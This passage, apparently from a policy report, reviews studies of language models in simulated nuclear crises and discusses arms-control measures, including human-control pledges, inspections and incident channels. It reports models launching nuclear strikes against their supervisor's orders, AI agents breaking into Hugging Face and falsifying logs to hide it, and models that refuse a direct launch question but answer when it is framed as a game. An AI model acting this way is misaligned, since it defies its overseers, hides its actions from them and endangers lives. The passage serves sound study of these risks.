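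In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns and had sometimes done less than it threatened. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing again and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons but predicted only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won the game.

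The deadline effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in the eight deadline games. But GPT-5.2 played Gemini, the weakest player, in five of those eight games and in only one of the four open-ended games. The results against Claude are stronger evidence, since GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. The deadline scenarios also had higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the government, so time pressure may not be the only cause. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports Payne's interpretation. In its simpler game, models including GPT-5 were more likely to attack each other simultaneously if they knew when the game would end.

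### Newer models and more questions

Newer models have since replaced all three of Payne's players. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest later test, with about 380,000 answers from eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The models read a scenario and recommended one of several options, rather than playing against each other. In crisis scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to nuclear use.

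Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Answers also varied when researchers asked the same crisis question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

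The advice also varied by country. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

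*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) examines a case particularly relevant to deterrence, in which the rival cannot retaliate. The model advises a nuclear state in the last round of a game against a non-nuclear state, and launching guarantees victory. Even when the model's side was already certain to win, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But when its side was losing, Claude Opus recommended a launch in 90 percent of runs.

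The game is artificial, but a government that wrongly believed it could disarm its rival would describe its situation to a model in much the same way. Many of these models would then recommend a first strike. Their reasoning would be correct but based on a false premise, so better reasoning would help only if it included questioning the government's description.

### When each side has a different adviser

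Suppose Arden thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Belmar is planning an attack, and is certain that Belmar would make a nuclear threat before attacking. Belmar then makes a nuclear threat. To interpret it, Arden needs to know how often Belmar makes such threats when it isn't planning to attack.

Arden's officers are used to their own model, which recommends nuclear threats in 8 percent of crises, and they assume Belmar's is similar. They calculate the chance of attack as

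*0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08) = 58 percent*

But Belmar follows a model that recommends threats in 22 percent of crises, which makes the chance only 34 percent. If Arden also has secret access to Belmar's command network that it thinks has an 80 percent chance of working, its threshold for striking first is 52 percent. Arden then attacks because it has misjudged how often Belmar's model recommends threats.

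Belmar would make the opposite mistake about Arden. Belmar's officers are used to frequent threats, so after a threat from Arden they would estimate the chance of attack at 34 percent when they should estimate it at 58 percent. They might then ignore a serious warning, as Gemini did.

Each side could try to learn the other's habits by testing the commercial model it uses. But Arden might not know what instructions Belmar's officers give the model, or which documents it can consult. Arden might also test the model in the wrong language. When neither side in Touchent's game was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. Arden would also have to ask each question many times, and it could miss a change like GPT-5.2's if it tested without a deadline.

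Giving both sides the same model would not guarantee peace either. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were used on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond saying that it might use nuclear weapons.

### Changing the instructions

Users can make a model less escalatory without retraining it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the conflict-free scenario of Rivera and colleagues with a small model from Mistral. They tried changing its instructions and lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

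| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation before it acts | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, although there had been only about six in the ten unmodified runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in such games is not a fixed property of the model. But they tested only one small model, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave up everything it wanted could still have had an excellent score.

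This omission matters because too much restraint can weaken deterrence. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's rivals learned that they could safely escalate against it. Arden would want a model that neither provokes Belmar nor convinces it that Arden will never fight, and an escalation score can't measure that.

Instructions can also make a model more aggressive. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the instructions primed them for coercion. A rival can't see these instructions, so Belmar wouldn't know whether Arden's officers had told their model to stay calm or to apply pressure.

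### Are the simulations realistic?

Models' behaviour in simulations may not carry over to real crises, because nothing real is at stake. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, and the models still escalated. But the models may still have treated the scenario as fiction, since its countries were named after colours. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part when the same choice was presented as a move in a game. An officer's real request might resemble either the direct question or the game, depending on its wording.

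Critics also say the games encourage escalation. This is a strong objection to Payne's most striking result, the absence of concessions. Players gained territory by acting more forcefully than their rival, and no settlement could benefit both sides. In one scenario, players read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". But the rules can't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude played so differently under them. Jensen and colleagues awarded no points for aggression, but their models still recommended nuclear threats fairly often.

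Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the models echo what strategists have written. The classic texts cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that their threats will be believed. In their view, games between models provide data about models and very little about how human leaders would behave.

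Simulated crises played by language models can't replace wargames with people, but they do provide evidence about how a model behaves, which an officer who asks it for advice needs to know. If a model recommends a nuclear threat because its training data contained too much Cold War strategy, the recommendation is no safer to follow.

The most serious gap is that no human reviewed the models' actions before they took effect. A commander could reject bad advice, and the West Point cadets who identified aircraft followed wrong AI advice only about 8 percent of the time. But a commander can also use a model to support a decision already made. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, an officer who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once.

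Researchers could measure the effect of a model's advice by giving the same crisis to teams of experts and letting only half of the teams consult the model. If 10 percent of teams chose a dangerous option without the model and 20 percent did with it, the researchers would need about 400 teams to detect the difference reliably, compared with the 48 that Lamparth and colleagues had.

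## Agreements on human control and on reducing misjudgement

No treaty can guarantee that Arden's officers will read Belmar correctly, whether they consult a language model or rely on their own judgment. But the two governments can make some mistakes less likely by agreeing to share information or to avoid acts that look like the start of an attack.

### Which errors an agreement can correct

A limit on forces caps or bans certain weapons. A pledge of conduct is a promise about how a state will behave with the weapons it has, for example that only the president can order a launch. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or a rule of conduct meant to prevent war by mistake without limiting forces, so some pledges of conduct are also confidence-building measures. Wehsener and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include promises to renounce AI in certain weapons, agreed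 standards, training for officials and better crisis communications.

| Error in a crisis | Agreement that could correct it |
|---|---|
| Arden takes an accident for a deliberate attack | Rules and a channel for incidents |
| Belmar takes a missile test for an attack | Advance notice of tests |
| Arden trusts its own warning software too much | Shared testing standards |
| Belmar thinks a spy in its command network is preparing a strike | A promise to stay out of such networks |
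| Belmar thinks Arden has let a machine control its missiles | A pledge of human control |
| Arden wrongly thinks it can disarm Belmar | A limit on Arden's warheads |

The last error is the most dangerous, because it lowers Arden's threshold for striking first from 0.97 to 0.33. A limit on warheads wouldn't improve Arden's judgment of its software, but it could make the software matter less. In the earlier example, Arden needed at least five warheads for each moving launcher. If a treaty limited Arden to 200 warheads, Arden could destroy at most 40 of Belmar's 50 launchers, however well it tracked them. Conventional missiles might make up part of the difference, so the treaty might have to cover them too.

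### Pledges of human control

Governments have concentrated on the fear that a machine might order a nuclear launch.

| Date | States | What they agreed or promised | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Joint working paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two summaries of a meeting |
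| September 2026 | United States, China | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate lists of results |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in major military operations | An American official's spoken account |

The three Western states made their promise at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year also promises "a human in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. McGuire, who had suggested such a statement while working at the White House in 2021, told Schneider that Pentagon officials found it odd and asked why anyone would use AI that way. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had bigger things to argue about. The pledge therefore recorded what the United States already intended, and probably changed little.

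China's commitment is narrower than the 2022 promises, which also cover the actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House announced in November 2024 that President Biden and President Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary echoed this, but neither government specified further talks or action. Pranay Vaddi, Biden's former adviser on arms control, told Schneider that he wouldn't call it an agreement, only evidence that both countries had the same intention.

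The next contacts came under President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence". According to the White House's list of results from the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical on both points. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in connection with the dialogue or the channel.

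On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had gone further. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview he applied the rule to "any military decisions", which would cover far more. No written statement released after the talks records the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

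Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States as having made these pledges, but Russia has not joined them. Russia did sign a statement by all five recognised nuclear states in January 2022, which Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* prints in Spanish. The five said they intended to maintain and strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use, but did not mention AI.

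In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Russia, China and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three countries set no timetable, and President Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply.

### What the pledges leave out

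In the texts, the four states promise human control. Horowitz summarises their position as a promise not to integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, which is a different commitment. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the texts as a ban on AI in nuclear command.

Belmar could keep a pledge like the 2024 one and still rely on AI for almost everything before the launch order. One model could report an attack, a second could choose the targets for retaliation, and a third could draft the president's options. The president would then decide using information that no person had checked. The 2022 wording does cover actions that inform a decision, but an officer who reads the model's warning and passes it on might count as a human in the loop.

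The pledges also don't specify when a person has to exercise control. If Belmar's president switched on an automatic retaliation system and died before it fired, Belmar could still argue that a human had made the decision. The Arms Control Association points out that nuclear states have not agreed on definitions of human control and have no way to hold one another to account. It proposes a formal, ideally binding, commitment and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be more useful than a general promise because engineers could build it into the system, although a rival would still have to trust that it was there.

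How much should a pledge reassure a rival that can't check it? Suppose Arden thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Belmar has automated its launches. A government that had done so would sign a pledge 60 percent of the time, and one that hadn't would sign 90 percent of the time. If Belmar signs, Arden's estimate should fall to

*0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 14 percent*

That is a small improvement. A pledge may have more effect inside the government that makes it, because a general who wanted an automated system would have to persuade the president to break a public promise.

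### Inspections that help an attacker

Belmar could offer more reassurance by letting Arden inspect its command system, but Arden might learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which Perry World House cites, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states sign so few arms control agreements. A state will sign only if inspections would catch cheating by its rival and wouldn't make its own forces too vulnerable. One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s, whose government feared that weapons inspectors would help the United States attack it.

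Suppose Arden wants to check that Belmar's software can't launch missiles by itself.

| What Belmar shows Arden | Chance of detecting a hidden automatic mode | Launchers Arden could then find, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and interviews with officers | 10% | 0 |
| The system running in an exercise | 40% | 10 |
| All the code, data and connections | 90% | 45 |

If Arden insists on at least an 80 percent chance of detection, and Belmar refuses to expose more than five launchers, no inspection satisfies both. They can't make a deal even if Belmar has no automatic mode and would gladly prove it.

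Missiles are easier to inspect. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. If Belmar declared 50 missiles with one warhead each but secretly put three on each of ten missiles, inspectors who checked ten at random would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one violation, without learning where Belmar would hide its launchers in a crisis.

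Inspectors have also found ways to distinguish weapons that look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how they enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which the inspectors could measure. AI has no equivalent test, because researchers can partly work out what a neural network is doing, but not well enough to give proof that all experts would accept. Even if they could, Belmar might replace the software after the inspectors left.

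New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries that the US arsenal was too small now that China was expanding its own. Inspections had stopped years earlier, first because of the pandemic and then because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellite images still show silos, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Each side may therefore overestimate the other's forces, as the United States did during the missile gap, and the treaty no longer limits how large that error could be.

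### Why states wait

Even a government that expects to benefit from an agreement may prefer to postpone it. One reason, for which Perry World House cites Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026), is that states want to keep their options open while they are still learning what an emerging technology can do. If Arden gives up AI tracking of submarines now, it might later discover that it had given up a decisive advantage, or that the method never worked, in which case it could have traded a worthless programme for a real concession.

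States have more reason to put off an agreement when they can't tell how well a weapon performs. When both sides can see its performance, they can estimate what each would lose under a ban. Arden knows little about Belmar's AI programme and may not understand its own, so it can't tell whether a deal is fair. But waiting makes a deal harder to reach, because by the time Arden knows what its system can do, its officers will have built their war plans around it.

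*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that it may be too early to limit military AI, because countries are still working out how they want to use it and the technology may change during negotiations. It recommends starting with confidence-building measures. Perry World House is less worried about the pace of change, because armed forces will take years to absorb the systems that an agreement reached now would cover. That argument supports rules about warning centres and command procedures better than it supports rules about a particular algorithm.

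### Four proposals

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum for sharing information about how armed forces deploy systems that use machine learning. It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972 after their ships had harassed each other for years. The navies promised to avoid collisions, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and to meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The 1972 agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have.

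Such an agreement would address the danger that a rival mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack. In the earlier example, a software fault made one of Belmar's coastal batteries sink an Arden warship. Belmar would call this an accident, but it would say the same if it had meant to sink the ship. The agreement might have had Belmar announce beforehand which batteries were in automatic mode and hand over the battery's records afterwards. Both steps would make its explanation more believable, although Arden could also use detailed records to learn how to fool the battery.

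In 2014 the United States and China signed memoranda on encounters at sea and in the air and on notifying each other of major military activities, according to udn's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*. They could extend these memoranda to uncrewed ships and aircraft without negotiating a new treaty. But they have broken off military contacts during past political disputes, when they were most likely to need those contacts.

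The new channel for AI incidents could deal with a different kind of accident, in which an AI agent breaks into a rival's network without orders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Experts told VOA that the two governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim that an AI agent had acted without orders.

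**Notification of tests.** In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours in advance, and the agreement continued with Russia. Such a notice could have helped in March 1980, when four Soviet training launches from submarines set off an American threat assessment. Notices work because the receiving side can compare them with what its sensors show. If Arden announces two missiles heading north and Belmar's radars show six heading east, Belmar knows the notice doesn't explain those six.

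Notice of software tests would be much less useful, because Belmar has no sensor that could confirm them. Arden could more usefully announce large exercises with autonomous drones, or any trial in which its warning system handles simulated attacks. Belmar would then be less likely to misread the alerts that followed.

In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Perry World House points out that governments could refer to already public standards without exposing secret programmes.

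This proposal could correct a state's false beliefs about its own systems. If Chinese engineers found that a type of warning algorithm mistakes reflected sunlight for rockets, American engineers could test theirs for the same fault without either side revealing its software. But better testing is not always stabilising, because a shared test for telling launchers from decoys would help whichever side was hunting the launchers. The exchange should therefore cover warning and safety but not targeting. Trump may not agree even to that. When reporters asked him about AI in September, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

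**Restraint towards nuclear command networks.** Arden and Belmar could promise not to break into the networks that control each other's nuclear weapons. This would reduce the chance that Belmar finds spying software on its network and thinks a first strike is coming.

Such a promise would be hard to verify, because a successful intruder leaves few traces. It could also make each discovery more frightening. Suppose that without the promise, 95 of every 100 intrusions are for spying and 5 are to prepare an attack. The promise stops 80 of the spying operations but only one of the attack preparations. Belmar then faces 19 intrusions, of which 4 are preparations for an attack, or 21 percent, up from 5 percent. The promise would probably still be worthwhile, because Belmar would have far fewer discoveries to misread, but Belmar would have good reason to react more strongly to each one.

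The two sides would also have to say which networks they meant. Many serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and a complete list would show hackers where to look. In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia criticised a related practice, American plans for "left-of-launch" operations, which disable missiles before they take off, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. They might welcome American restraint, but a mutual promise would also restrict their own hacking.

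### China and the case for secrecy

China has long refused to join talks with the United States and Russia on reducing all three arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. A smaller power also has a military reason to keep the size of its arsenal secret. Suppose Belmar has 50 launchers and Arden can destroy 50, but Arden thinks Belmar is equally likely to have 50 or 80. Arden would then see an even chance of 30 launchers surviving an attack, which should be enough to deter it. If Belmar truthfully declared 50, it would lose that protection, because Arden would know it could destroy them all.

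Wu's account of China's reliance on "first strike uncertainty" follows this logic. It explains why openness can be dangerous for a state with a weak second-strike capability, even if the state has no aggressive plans. But secrecy can also backfire. Arden may prepare for 80 launchers and build more missiles, which makes Belmar's real force of 50 less safe. The argument for secrecy is weaker for a state with a large, secure arsenal, which could often reduce its rival's temptation to attack by showing how much would survive.

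Belmar has reason to hide the number and locations of its launchers, but it can still tell Arden which officer to phone after a collision or when it plans to test a missile. Chinese policy seems to make roughly this distinction. In Shenzhen, Xi called for open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

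China also appears keener than the United States on a new military memorandum about crisis communication. Xinhua announced in September that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude one as soon as possible, but the White House left it off its list of results. Kommersant's *США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум перед саммитом в Шэньчжэне*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that China proposed the memorandum and that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Existing arrangements suit accidental collisions, but experts cited in the article consider them inadequate for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.
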